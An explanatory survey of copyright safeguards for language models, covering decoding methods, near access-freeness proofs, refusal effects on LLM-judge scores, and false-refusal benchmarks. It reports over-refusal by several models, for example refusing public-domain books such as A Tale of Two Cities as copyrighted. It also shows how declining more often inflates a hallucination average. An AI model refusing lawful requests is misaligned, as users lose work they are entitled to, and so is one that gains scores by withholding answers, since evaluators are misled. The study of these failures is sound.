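In 2024, Wei and colleagues compared several safeguards on their benchmark, CoTaEval. It combines eight measures of similarity to the protected text with tests of factual knowledge, general ability and speed. The results below are for Llama 2 7B, which the researchers had trained further on news articles to make it memorise them. The model is now very old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. A higher win rate means less copying. MT-Bench tests general conversation and is scored out of 10.

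| Method | Win rate against copying | Questions on protected articles (F1) | MT-Bench | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.6% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 1.00× |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 4.4 | 1.00× |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 4.7 | 0.94× |
| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 4.7 | 0.53× |
| Random noise in the top scores | 28.9% | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.99× |
| Best unlearning method | 66.2% | 28.3 | 2.4 | 1.00× |

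No method did well on every measure. The four unlearning methods reduced the model's ability to answer questions about the protected articles by roughly 30% to 60%. They did similar damage to its knowledge of other news articles that were not unlearning targets.

R-CAD seems to have preserved the facts perfectly, but only because it was mostly inactive during that test. It switches on when it finds a protected passage close enough to the prompt, and for a short factual question it usually doesn't find one. When Wei and colleagues gave it the source article for each question, the F1 score fell from 40.5 to 5.7. Zhang and colleagues also found no loss on factual questions with R-CAD, possibly because it was mostly inactive in their test too.

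### Anchored Decoding

Several newer methods combine two models, because a passage that only one of them has memorised will have a low probability under the other. CP-Fuse requires two models whose training data share no protected work, and generates text from a probability distribution close to both of theirs. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from a small model, which has usually memorised less, and keeps the large model's probabilities for all other words. It can't interrupt a passage that contains none of the words on its list, and each language needs its own list.

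He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, pair an ordinary "risky" model with a "safe" one that has learned only from public-domain and openly licensed text. Their method stays as close as possible to the risky model, which writes better and knows more, while limiting how far it can move from the safe one. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ p_s) = Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / p_s(y))

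The sum is over all possible outputs y. The combined distribution is p, and the safe model's distribution is p_s. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as p gives more probability to outputs that are unlikely under p_s. The deployer sets a budget K for the whole answer.

Finding the best distribution over all possible answers would take far too long, so Anchored Decoding solves a smaller problem for each token. If it can spend k_t at step t, the best choice is a weighted geometric mean of the two models:

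p* = (1/Z) × p_s^(λ/(1+λ)) × p_r^(1/(1+λ))

Here p_r is the risky model's distribution, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The program searches for the λ that just meets the budget. When λ is 0, the result is the risky model's distribution unchanged, and as λ grows, it approaches the safe model's.

Suppose the risky model gives "hangers" a probability of 99% and "cables" 1%, while the safe model gives them 20% and 80%. The risky model's divergence from the safe model is then about 1.54, in natural logarithms. Setting λ to 1 gives the two models equal weight, which lowers the probability of "hangers" to 83% and the divergence to 0.93. If the divergences across all steps add up to no more than K, the whole answer stays within that limit too.

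Two further rules determine when the system can use its budget. The first, the prefix debt, makes the system more cautious when the prompt itself looks memorised. For each token in the prompt, the system calculates log(p_r/p_s), which is large if the risky model gave the token a much higher probability than the safe model did. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts the result from the budget. He and colleagues found that copying tends to begin near the start of an answer, so the debt restricts the system at the point where the risk is highest.

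The other rule is budget banking, which saves what the system doesn't spend:

k_t = max(0, (t + 1)k − amount already spent − prefix debt)

where k is the allowance per token and t starts at 0. With an allowance of 1 and a debt of 3, the first three tokens come from the safe model alone. The fourth can cost up to 1. If it costs only 0.2, the fifth can cost up to 1.8. This beat a fixed allowance in He and colleagues' tests, because most tokens cost little and a few cost a lot.

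### Closing 75% of the copying gap

He and colleagues tested copying on excerpts from 16 novels that are still in copyright in the United States. They treated the safe model's score as the lowest realistic level of overlap and calculated how much of the gap each method closed:

(risky model's score − method's score) / (risky model's score − safe model's score)

They averaged this over six measures of copying and compared the methods at settings that closed at least 75% of the gap. Another model rated the fluency of the novel continuations from 1 to 5. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web search results supported. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, with the much smaller TinyComma 1.8B as the safe model.

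| Method | Factuality | Fluency | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 | 1.1× |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 | 1.3× |
| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 | 2.0× |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 | 1.0× |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 | 1.3× |
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 | not reported |

A system prompt never closed as much as 75% of the gap. CP-Fuse may have done badly partly because He and colleagues used it with a large and a small model, when it is designed for two models of equal ability.

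Anchored Decoding was clearly the best of these methods, and it added little delay because the second model is small. Another version works on bytes instead of tokens, so it can pair models with different vocabularies. This version scored as high as 0.56 for factuality and 4.46 for fluency with Llama 4 Scout.

But a factuality score of 0.53 means that nearly half of the claims had no support. Some of these errors would have occurred without any safeguard, since the test used base models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The method can add others, because an obscure fact that only the risky model knows produces the same disagreement between the two models as a memorised sentence, so the system may suppress both. He et al. acknowledge this and found that a stronger safe model reduces the loss. They did not compare their method with one that declines, so the results don't show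 which approach reduces usefulness more.

### Why the budget can still pay for a long quote

Suppose the risky model has memorised a passage and gives every next token a probability of 100%, while the safe model gives each of those tokens 5%. Each token then uses log(1/0.05), or about 3, of the allowance. With an allowance of 3 per token, the system could reproduce the whole passage once it had cleared any prefix debt.

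A lower allowance makes this harder, but carrying over unused allowance can bring the problem back. If the allowance is 1 per token and the models agree on the first 100 tokens, the system accumulates about 100. It then uses 3 and gains 1 for each token it recites, so the accumulated allowance lasts for about 50 tokens, or 37 words. With an allowance of 0.1, it would accumulate about 10, which would last for only three or four tokens. The protection therefore depends heavily on the allowance, and He and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 20.

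The KL divergence is an average, which is why He and colleagues call their guarantee average-case. They also tested a worst-case version that limits how much more likely any single token can become. It gave a better trade-off for fluency but a worse one for factuality. Even this version only makes a long quote less likely, and He and colleagues say their method does not eliminate copied passages. The 75% figure is also an average, so the outputs could still include one very long quote.

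### Cohen's objection to near access-freeness

Anchored Decoding's budget is a form of near access-freeness, a property that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. Their idea was that a model is unlikely to copy a novel if it behaves almost like a model that never had access to it. In the strict version, which limits the worst case, a budget of k bits guarantees that

P(model copies the work) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model copies the work)

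*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can have this property and still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof concerns CP, the main method that Vyas and colleagues proposed. CP splits the training works between two models, gives each possible output the smaller of their two probabilities, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This normally suppresses text from a book that only one model was trained on.

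Cohen imagines a training procedure that teaches a model to return a work when prompted with a description of its ideas. Given a book's description, the model that has seen the book returns it with 100% probability, while the other model gives it a tiny but nonzero probability. The book is then the only output that both models consider possible, so taking the smaller probability for each output and rescaling raises the book's probability to 100%. A prompt that merely described the themes of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* could return the whole book.

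That proof does not apply directly to Anchored Decoding. CP's budget varies with the prompt and becomes too large to be meaningful in this case, whereas Anchored Decoding fixes its budget in advance.

Cohen's other proof does apply to a fixed budget, however small. A safe model could answer every question with a fair coin flip, while a second model comes up heads 51% of the time when the corresponding digit in a novel's computer file is 1. The two differ by less than 0.03 bits per answer, but a user who asks often enough can work out every digit. Anchored Decoding starts a new budget with each answer, so its guarantee has the same gap. Nobody would build such a model on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice, but the proofs show that it cannot guarantee protection against copying on its own.

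Cohen proposes a different guarantee, named after the "clean room" in which engineers design a compatible product without seeing the original. If a user would copy a work with probability at most β when the model had been trained without that work or anything derived from it, the probability of copying with the real model must be at most κ.

Cohen proves that a developer can provide this guarantee under two conditions. The developer must train with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single item has much influence on the model. The training data must also be "golden", meaning that no more than one item contains or derives from any copyrighted work. A novel and a review that quotes it could not both be included. The guarantee is then

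κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ

where N is the number of copyrighted works that the data draw on, and ε and δ describe the strength of the privacy protection (lower is stronger).

Cohen takes ε = 5 and N = 200,000 as an example. If δ is zero, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen gives one in a million, which doesn't match the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

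Cohen calls it "hopeless" to build a golden dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch, but thinks it is feasible to build one with tens of thousands of items for fine-tuning. The clean-room guarantee is therefore not yet a practical alternative to declining for most deployers.

### Suppressing features inside the model

*SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2026) intervenes earlier, before the model calculates any token scores. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each ideally representing one concept. It picks the 1,000 features that most reliably respond more to protected texts than to general ones, and sets each to zero whenever it becomes strongly active.

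On news articles with Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, SCOPE's average win rate against copying was 71.7%, compared with 64.5% for MemFree and 64.1% for R-CAD. With SCOPE, the model's F1 score on questions about the protected articles fell only slightly, from 60.9 to 59.4. SCOPE doesn't need to search a list of protected works while the model is writing.

These features probably do not represent copyright. Zhang, Hu and Wan found that they correspond to things such as dialogue between characters and changes in the plot, which the public-domain *Frankenstein* has as well as *Harry Potter*. The main measure of copying was similarity in meaning, so SCOPE could score well by avoiding facts and ideas that anyone may use. The results don't include the length of the longest copied passage, and the method offers no guarantee against copying.

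### When steering can replace declining

Steering works best for a company that runs its own model and wants to reduce copying from memory, for instance in a tool for writing fiction. Small changes in wording do little harm there, and an interrupted story would annoy users. Unlike a matching filter, Anchored Decoding needs no index, so it can protect a little-known novelist whose books nobody has indexed, as long as the safe model has not learned them from quotations in openly licensed text.

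A company that uses a model hosted by another developer usually cannot steer it this way. MemFree, R-CAD and Anchored Decoding need the model's token scores or probabilities, and SCOPE needs its internal activity. The company has to check the finished text instead.

Anchored Decoding also isn't designed for protected text in the prompt, such as an article that a search tool has fetched. The safe model receives the article too, so it may assign a fairly high probability to the next copied sentence, and copying it would then use little of the budget. MemFree can handle this case if its list includes the article, but slightly changed text can still get past it.

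Steering cannot replace declining when a deployer has promised that no indexed passage over a certain length will appear in an answer. The deployer could still steer the model first, check the answer, and decline only if it contains such a passage. He et al. think their method could work alongside such checks but leave the combination to future research, so nobody yet knows how many refusals it would avoid.

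## Measuring what declining does to relevance, faithfulness and hallucination

Zhang and colleagues scored BloomScrub's answers to the same prompts with refusals off and then on. Their models always picked the most likely next token, so most answers should have been identical in both runs. With refusals on, "Sorry, I am unable to respond." replaced every answer that still had a long quote after rewriting. Any change in the average scores therefore comes from those replacements.

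### How a language model graded the answers

Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than the ones that wrote and rewrote the answers, judged the answers. For each article, it received the opening used as the prompt, the article's real next 200 tokens as a reference, and the system's continuation. It rated relevance, faithfulness and hallucination with separate prompts, each time writing a short explanation before giving a score from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better on all three.

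| Score | What earns a 1 | What earns a 3 | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Mostly off the topic of the prompt | Mostly on topic, with small digressions | Entirely on topic, with a complete response |
| Faithfulness | Serious errors or unsupported claims, and little resemblance to the reference | Mostly accurate, with small errors or gaps | No errors, and full agreement with the reference |
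| Hallucination | Many invented details | A few minor inventions | No inventions, and full agreement with the reference |

The faithfulness and hallucination scores depend heavily on the reference. Suppose a newspaper's story about a closed bridge continues with bus diversions, but the model writes that the bridge opened in 1931. Even if that is true, the judge may treat it as invented because the reference doesn't confirm it. This probably helps explain why even the model without a safeguard scored only 2.2 for faithfulness and 2.3 for hallucination on the *New York Times* articles. One unsupported claim can also lower both scores, because both prompts include an instruction to look for such claims.

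An exact copy of the article's next paragraphs would score 5 on all of these rubrics, even though the safeguard has to prevent copying. A good paraphrase could score equally well, so rewriting doesn't necessarily lower the scores. But the scores measure how well a system continues an article, which few users ask for, and may not predict how well it answers questions.

None of the rubrics mentions refusals, and a refusal fits them badly. A 5 for hallucination requires an answer to contain no inventions and to agree with the reference, and a refusal meets only the first requirement. For faithfulness, a refusal resembles the reference as little as an answer that deserves a 1, but it contains no errors. The judge could reasonably have given it several different scores.

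### Scores with and without refusals

The table shows the results with a threshold of 50 characters. Like the other BloomScrub results, they are historical.

| Measure | *Times*, refusals off | *Times*, refusals on | CNN, refusals off | CNN, refusals on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-quote rate at 50 characters | 10.9% | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Long-quote rate at 100 characters | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
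| Longest match with the real continuation, in characters | 54 | 41 | 50 | 42 |
| Relevance score | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Faithfulness score | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Hallucination score (higher is better) | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Relevance fell by 0.3 on the *Times* and 0.2 on CNN, while faithfulness fell by 0.1 on both. Zhang and colleagues describe these losses as small. They attribute the improved hallucination score to refusals, which contain no hallucinated claims.

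### Working out how often the system declined

The paper doesn't report how often BloomScrub declined or how the judge scored the refusals, but simple arithmetic gives a good estimate. Suppose the system withholds a share a of its answers. Let s be the average score of the answers it releases, w the average score the withheld answers would have received, and r the score of a refusal. Then

average with refusals off = (1 − a) × s + a × w

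average with refusals on = (1 − a) × s + a × r

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

change in average score = a × (r − w)

Released answers score the same whether or not the system can decline, so the change in the average score depends only on how often it declines and on the difference in score between a refusal and the answer it replaces.

Estimating how often the system declined requires assuming that the judge gave each refusal a 1 for relevance, a 1 for faithfulness and a 5 for hallucination, and that the withheld answers were, on average, as good as the rest. On the *Times* articles, each refusal then lowers relevance from an average of 2.9 to 1, a loss of 1.9 points. A drop of 0.3 in average relevance implies that the system declined about 16% of the time (0.3 / 1.9).

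That estimate is rough because the paper rounds its scores to one decimal place. The 2.9 could be anything from 2.85 to 2.95, and the 2.6 anything from 2.55 to 2.65, so the abstention rate could be anywhere from 10.8% to 20.5%. The same calculation for the other scores gives these ranges.

| Score | Implied abstention rate, *Times* | Implied abstention rate, CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 10.8% to 20.5% | 4.4% to 12.8% |
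| Faithfulness | 0% to 17.4% | 0% to 12.9% |
| Hallucination | 7.0% to 13.6% | 0% to 7.8% |
| Rates that fit all three | 10.8% to 13.6% | 4.4% to 7.8% |

BloomScrub therefore probably declined about 11% to 14% of the *Times* prompts and 4% to 8% of the CNN ones. These estimates fit the long-quote rates of 10.9% and 5.6% well, since the system declines when it cannot remove a long quote. The true abstention rates may be slightly higher than the long-quote rates, because the latter don't count the quotes that BloomScrub joins from different articles.

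The close fit supports the assumptions but doesn't prove them. For example, the withheld answers may have been more relevant than average because each contained wording from a real news article. If they would have scored 3.2 instead of 2.9, the lowest abstention rate that fits the *Times* scores would be 9% instead of 11%.

### Fewer inventions because of fewer answers

On the *Times* articles, the model with no safeguard had a hallucination score of 2.3 (higher is better). BloomScrub's rewriting lowered the score to 2.1, and its refusals then raised it to 2.4 without changing any of the answers that users would receive. The slightly better final score is therefore not evidence that BloomScrub makes a model more accurate.

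Declining could in principle have helped by removing the worst answers, but that can't explain a gain this large. Suppose the system withheld 12% of its answers and every one of them deserved a 1. The remaining answers would then average

(2.1 − 0.12 × 1) / 0.88 = 2.25

Removing bad answers could achieve this at most, which is still well short of 2.4. The rest of the increase must come from the high scores given to the refusals themselves. If the withheld answers were about average, the answers users received still scored only 2.1, and the whole gain came from refusals.

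A system can improve its average hallucination score just by declining more often. Each additional 10% of *Times* answers withheld would add about 0.3 to the score, and a system that refused everything would get a perfect 5. An evaluator who used this average to choose between safeguards would therefore favour the one that answers less.

The gain still has some value, because a refusal doesn't mislead anyone. A reader of the rewritten Gardasil story might have been better off with no answer than with its muddled percentages. But BloomScrub declines when an answer contains a long quote, whether or not the answer is accurate. Copied text may be more accurate than the model's own, so the system might withhold some of its most accurate answers.

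### What the refusal contains

The refusal in this experiment gives no reason and no help. If it named the article and told the user where to read it, the judge might give it a 2 for relevance, or a 3 if it also included a short summary. The table shows how each version would change the average *Times* scores if the system declined 12% of the time, with all refusal scores assumed.

| Reply | Assumed scores (relevance, faithfulness, hallucination) | Change in relevance | Change in faithfulness | Change in hallucination score |
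|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1, 1, 5 | −0.23 | −0.13 | +0.35 |
| Refusal that names the article | 2, 1, 5 | −0.11 | −0.13 | +0.35 |
| Refusal with a short summary | 3, 2, 4 | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.23 |

If the system offers a summary when it declines, average relevance on the *Times* stays at 2.9. On CNN, where the system declined perhaps 6% of the time, the average would fall by only 0.02 and still round to 3.3. The drop in relevance that Zhang and colleagues measured therefore comes mostly from refusals that offer nothing, and a deployer can avoid much of it without releasing any long quotes.

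Declining reduces hallucination less if the system offers a summary instead, because the summary can contain mistakes. A summary of the model's draft would repeat any fabrications in it. A summary of the real article would be more reliable, but the system would need a copy of the article, and a Bloom filter stores no readable text. An evaluator should therefore count the summary as an answer and check it for errors and long quotes like any other.

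Research on safety refusals suggests that users would notice the difference. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that flat refusals consistently produced the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The way the model responded explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its response, while the user's intent explained almost none. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises earlier user studies, which similarly found that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives. People who want a news article may react differently from those whose requests raised a safety concern, but there is no obvious reason they would like a bare refusal more.

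### Can a language model grade a refusal?

The entire difference between the two runs depends on the judge's score for the refusal, a single six-word sentence. If the judge had given it a 4 for hallucination instead of a 5, an abstention rate of 12% would have raised the *Times* score by 0.23 instead of 0.35. Errors in grading ordinary answers matter much less here because they affect both runs equally.

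Zhang and colleagues adapted their grading prompts from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. That result is old and concerns which of two chatbot answers people prefer, so it offers little guidance on how a judge should score a refusal from 1 to 5.

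More recent work found that language models used as judges can be too generous to refusals. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, compared models' ratings with those of human users. The models rated refusals much more favourably than people did when the refusal gave an ethical reason, such as possible harm. There was no such gap for technical refusals, such as a model saying it lacked current data.

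BloomScrub's refusal gives neither reason. If a deployer changed it to "I can't reproduce this article because that would infringe copyright", a judge might treat that as an ethical reason and raise the score, although the user would still learn nothing about the vaccine or the bridge. Pasch did not test copyright refusals, so a deployer should have people rate a sample before relying on a judge's scores.

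A judge's scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the answer. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studied how scores shift when researchers change the order of the rubric, the score labels, or the score attached to a reference answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including one related to length, and found severe biases in most of them, including strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Length could easily matter here, since the refusal is six words long and a typical answer is about 150.

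Model judges are better at recognising refusals than at grading quality. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three models to check translations and summaries of legal material for refusals. The models agreed almost perfectly on refusals (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.98, where 1 is complete agreement) but only roughly on quality, so the researchers dropped the quality score.

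Smaller judges can still make many mistakes. *AbstentionBench* (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to identify abstentions, and it matched human labels 88% of the time. Suppose a system declines 12% of requests, and a judge mislabels 12% of the refusals and 12% of the answers. The measured abstention rate would be about 21%, and half of the responses counted as refusals would be ordinary answers.

The definition of a refusal can matter even more than the choice of judge. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) counted abstentions in the same replies in two ways. For one model, the abstention rate was 20% when a grader read the replies and 1% when a rule counted only explicit declarations. The paper recommends that evaluators state which method they use and check important comparisons with a second one.

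BloomScrub's own refusals avoid this problem because the system inserts a fixed sentence and can log each one. But the log would miss refusals by the model itself. If Llama wrote "I can't continue this article", BloomScrub would find no long quote and release the reply as an answer. An evaluator needs the log to count BloomScrub's refusals and a judge, with some human checking, to count the model's.

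### What an evaluation should report

The clearest omission from Zhang and colleagues' results is coverage, the share of requests that receive a substantive answer. Based on the reconstruction above, coverage was about 86% to 89% for the *Times* and 92% to 96% for CNN.

An evaluation should also give the average scores of the released answers alone, which describe what users get when the system answers. For questions with a right answer, the equivalent measure is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, which Wen and colleagues call reliable accuracy. It can mislead on its own, because a system that answers only the easiest question in a hundred can score 100%. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of scientific questions, therefore recommends reading reliable accuracy alongside the abstention rate.

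Averages over all requests are useful too, since they include the users who got no answer. The evaluator then has to state how refusals count. A sensible rule would be to give a bare refusal a 1 for relevance and faithfulness and leave it out of the hallucination average. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), a study of models that judge answers about images, let its judges return "N/A" for responses they couldn't evaluate. It similarly left those cases out of the average, and it reported their share separately. That share exceeded 50% for some kinds of deliberately altered material, so marking refusals from the system's log is safer than leaving the decision to the judge, which may also exclude many ordinary answers.

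Some researchers combine accuracy and coverage in a single number. *MKA* (2025) multiplies them and calls the result effective accuracy. A system that answers half of all questions and gets 90% of those right scores 45%, and so does one that answers 90% and gets half of them right. But the first answers 5% of all questions wrongly and the second 45%, a difference that matters for hallucination and that the combined score doesn't show.

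An evaluator who runs the system can also keep the withheld answers and have the judge score them, instead of assuming they were average. This takes little extra work because the system has already generated the answers, and it would show whether the filter tends to withhold good answers or bad ones.

If one safeguard declines 5% of requests and another declines 20%, the second may score better on released answers just because it skipped the difficult requests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage, on the questions for which every method produced a valid output. A copyright evaluation could adjust both safeguards until each declines 10% of requests, then compare the remaining copying and the quality of the answers.

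Coverage also doesn't show whether the refusals were necessary. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the abstention rate separately for queries the model should decline and queries it could have answered. For copyright, the second group should include requests for public-domain texts.

Zhang and colleagues reported F1 scores for factual question answering only with refusals off, so the effect of refusals on those scores is still unknown. If the system declined 12% of the *Times* questions and those questions were as difficult as the rest, F1 would fall from 47.8% to about 42%, because a refusal contains none of the correct words. In practice, F1 would probably hardly change, since such short answers rarely contain a long quote.

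A more informative test would use questions that take a paragraph to answer, such as what the Gardasil trials found or why engineers closed the bridge, and count how many correct facts the user receives. Rewriting and declining could each reduce that number, and the test would show by how much.

### Why prompts taken from articles exaggerate the effect

An abstention rate of 11% to 14% would make a chatbot very annoying to use, but the experiment was designed to provoke copying. The model had been trained on the test articles and was given their exact openings to continue. Without a safeguard, about a fifth of its responses contained a copied passage longer than 100 characters.

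Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, instead gave chat models ordinary tasks, such as writing a travel blog post or a tutorial. About 2.5% of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. These rates are much lower than those Zhang and colleagues found, even though Aerni and colleagues compared the output with ten terabytes of web text and Zhang and colleagues used at most 28,000 articles. The 2.5% figure does not estimate how often a copyright filter would decline today, because the models are from 2024 and some of the web text was published without any objection to copying.

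Explanatory writing overlapped with existing web text three to ten times as much as creative writing did. Aerni and colleagues also examined more than 70,000 real conversations with older models and found roughly similar amounts of overlap, which suggests that their tasks were reasonably realistic. However, they removed refusals before scoring, so their results can't show how often the models declined.

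In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) prompted the same three open models with the openings of training documents and with ordinary sentences. The models' training data is public, so they could search all of it for matches. When the prompt was the first 50 tokens of a training document, the longest copied run in a response averaged 25 to 32 tokens, depending on the model and the training data. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, even one chosen to resemble the training data, the average was 13 to 18 tokens. Long responses copied in full were rare with either kind of prompt. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of the responses to document openings were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document, compared with at most 0.03% of the responses to ordinary sentences.

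Barmina and colleagues found that models given no prompt, or a single common word, reproduced about as much text as when given the openings of training documents, and sometimes more. Most of it was software licences, code and templates that appear many times in the training data. A filter that indexes such material could often decline to answer, with little benefit to any author.

Neither study tested a chatbot with a search tool, which may copy more because the article's text is in its context. A deployer therefore has to measure the abstention rate on its own users' requests, but it can still use the equation from the *Times* experiment. If a bare refusal lowers relevance by 1.9 points and the system declines one request in a thousand, the average falls by 0.0019 points. The average score would look unchanged even though a thousand requests in every million went unanswered, so the deployer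 should also report the number of refusals.

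## Finding the refusals that protect nobody

Counting refusals doesn't tell a deployer how many were necessary. A chatbot that declines to print a chapter of *Harry Potter* keeps a protected text from being copied, but if it declines to print a chapter of *Frankenstein*, the user loses a text that anyone may copy, and no author or publisher benefits. The second case is a false refusal, meaning that the system declined a request it could lawfully have answered.

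### Building the test

An evaluator looking for false refusals needs a set of requests that the system may lawfully answer and a similar set that it should decline. The examples below assume an American user in 2026.

| Type of request | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a protected work | The first page of William Faulkner's *Sanctuary* (1931) | A refusal with a summary or a link |
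| Text of a similar public-domain work | The first page of Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying* (1930) | The page |
| Openly licensed text | A paragraph from Wikipedia | The paragraph, with credit |
| Text that the user supplied | Clauses from the user's own lease | The clauses |
| Short quotation for criticism | An essay that discusses one sentence of *Sanctuary* | The essay, with the sentence and its source |
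| Summary | The plot of *Sanctuary* | A summary in new words |

The two novels make a good pair because Faulkner published them within a few months of each other. If a system answers one request and declines the other, the most likely reason is the difference in their copyright status. *As I Lay Dying* entered the American public domain in January 2026 and *Sanctuary* follows in January 2027, so the evaluator will soon need a new pair. In Germany, both novels stay in copyright until the end of 2032, so a system that adapts to the user's location should decline both requests there.

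The evaluator also has to label each request correctly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a test of copyright refusals whose sample requests include a passage from *The Cat in the Hat* and the first line of *The Great Gatsby*. *The Great Gatsby* is in the public domain in the United States and the EU. An evaluator who counts every refusal on such a list gives a system as much credit for a mistaken refusal as for a correct one.

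### Restraint or inability

A model that never copies protected books may be declining to recite them or may not have memorised them, and measuring how much it copies doesn't distinguish the two. Asking for public-domain books as well helps, because a model that recites *Moby Dick* but not *To Kill a Mockingbird* may be declining to recite the protected book.

Mueller and colleagues ran this comparison in early 2024 with 20 protected and 20 public-domain books, all popular and originally written in English. They asked seven chat models for as much of each book's text as possible, using 29 kinds of prompt. Some were plain requests for the first chapter. Others used simple tricks, such as telling the model to pretend the year was 2090.

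The researchers then read at least 260 responses per model for each set of books and gave each response one of seven labels:

- a copied passage of more than 160 characters, their threshold
- only shorter copied passages
- a refusal that cites copyright
- a refusal that gives another reason or none
- invented text presented as a quotation
- an answer without quotation, such as a summary
- anything else

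If several labels fitted a response, it got the one highest on the list. So a response that claimed to refuse but then printed a long passage counted as a long copy, and a refusal that came with a summary counted as a refusal.

They also calculated a copyright discrimination ratio:

CDR = SRR(protected books) / SRR(public-domain books)

The significant reproduction rate (SRR) is the average number of characters per book that a model copied in passages over the threshold. GPT-4 copied 774.5 characters per protected book and 33,034.1 per public-domain book, a ratio of 0.023. A lower ratio means the model copied less from protected books relative to public-domain ones.

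The table gives the results for five of the models, all of which are now historical.

| Model | Protected books: refused | Protected books: long copy | Public-domain books: refused | Public-domain books: long copy | Public-domain books: invented text | CDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.6% | 7.3% | 19.0% | 59.1% | 4.8% | 0.023 |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.0% | 1.2% | 91.1% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.023 |
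| Llama 2 70B | 44.1% | 8.8% | 11.5% | 17.8% | 39.0% | 0.367 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 52.2% | 0.022 |
| OpenGPT-X 7B | 4.4% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 67.6% | none |

GPT-4 wrongly refused 18% of the public-domain requests on copyright grounds, or 19% counting refusals for other reasons. Sometimes it gave an old book's correct publication date but still claimed the book was in copyright. GPT-3.5 cited copyright in 35% of its responses to public-domain requests and refused 91% of them overall. Because it refused almost everything, it copied long passages from protected books in only about 1% of its responses, compared with 7% for GPT-4.

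The two models nevertheless ended with the same ratio, 0.023. Mueller and colleagues' tests of earlier versions show how this happened. Between June and November 2023, GPT-3.5's copying fell by 98% for protected books and by 89% for public-domain books. GPT-4's copying fell by 77% for protected books but rose by 42% for public-domain books, so only GPT-4 became more useful to someone who wanted to read a public-domain author such as Dickens.

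Alpaca scored slightly better than either without refusing anything. Mueller and colleagues think this small model had room to memorise only very popular public-domain texts. Old books also appear in training data more often than new ones because anyone can republish them. A model with no copyright safeguard could therefore still have a ratio below 1. OpenGPT-X copied almost nothing from either set, so its ratio would be meaningless.

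The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the refusal rates for both sets of books and the share of public-domain requests that produced the real text. That share also helps detect invented text, which refusal rates don't measure. Llama 2 refused far fewer public-domain requests than GPT-3.5 did, but 39% of its responses to them were invented text. A student who quotes an invented page of *Moby Dick* in an essay is worse off than one who got a refusal.

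### Refusals of public-domain books and poems

When Liu, Sun and colleagues evaluated SHIELD, their system for looking up a work's copyright status, they also tested 100 books and 100 poems in the public domain. They used the same two kinds of prompt as for the protected books. The table compares the models' refusals without SHIELD. These results are from 2024. The count of refusals was inexact, so small differences mean little.

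| Model | Protected books | Public-domain books | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 1% | 1.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku refused protected and public-domain books equally often, so its refusals were no evidence that it could tell them apart. In one example it declined to recite *A Tale of Two Cities*, which Dickens published in 1859, because that would be "a direct copy of copyrighted material". Gemini 1.5 Pro did even worse, since it refused only public-domain books. Of the four models, only GPT-4o refused protected books much more often than public-domain ones.

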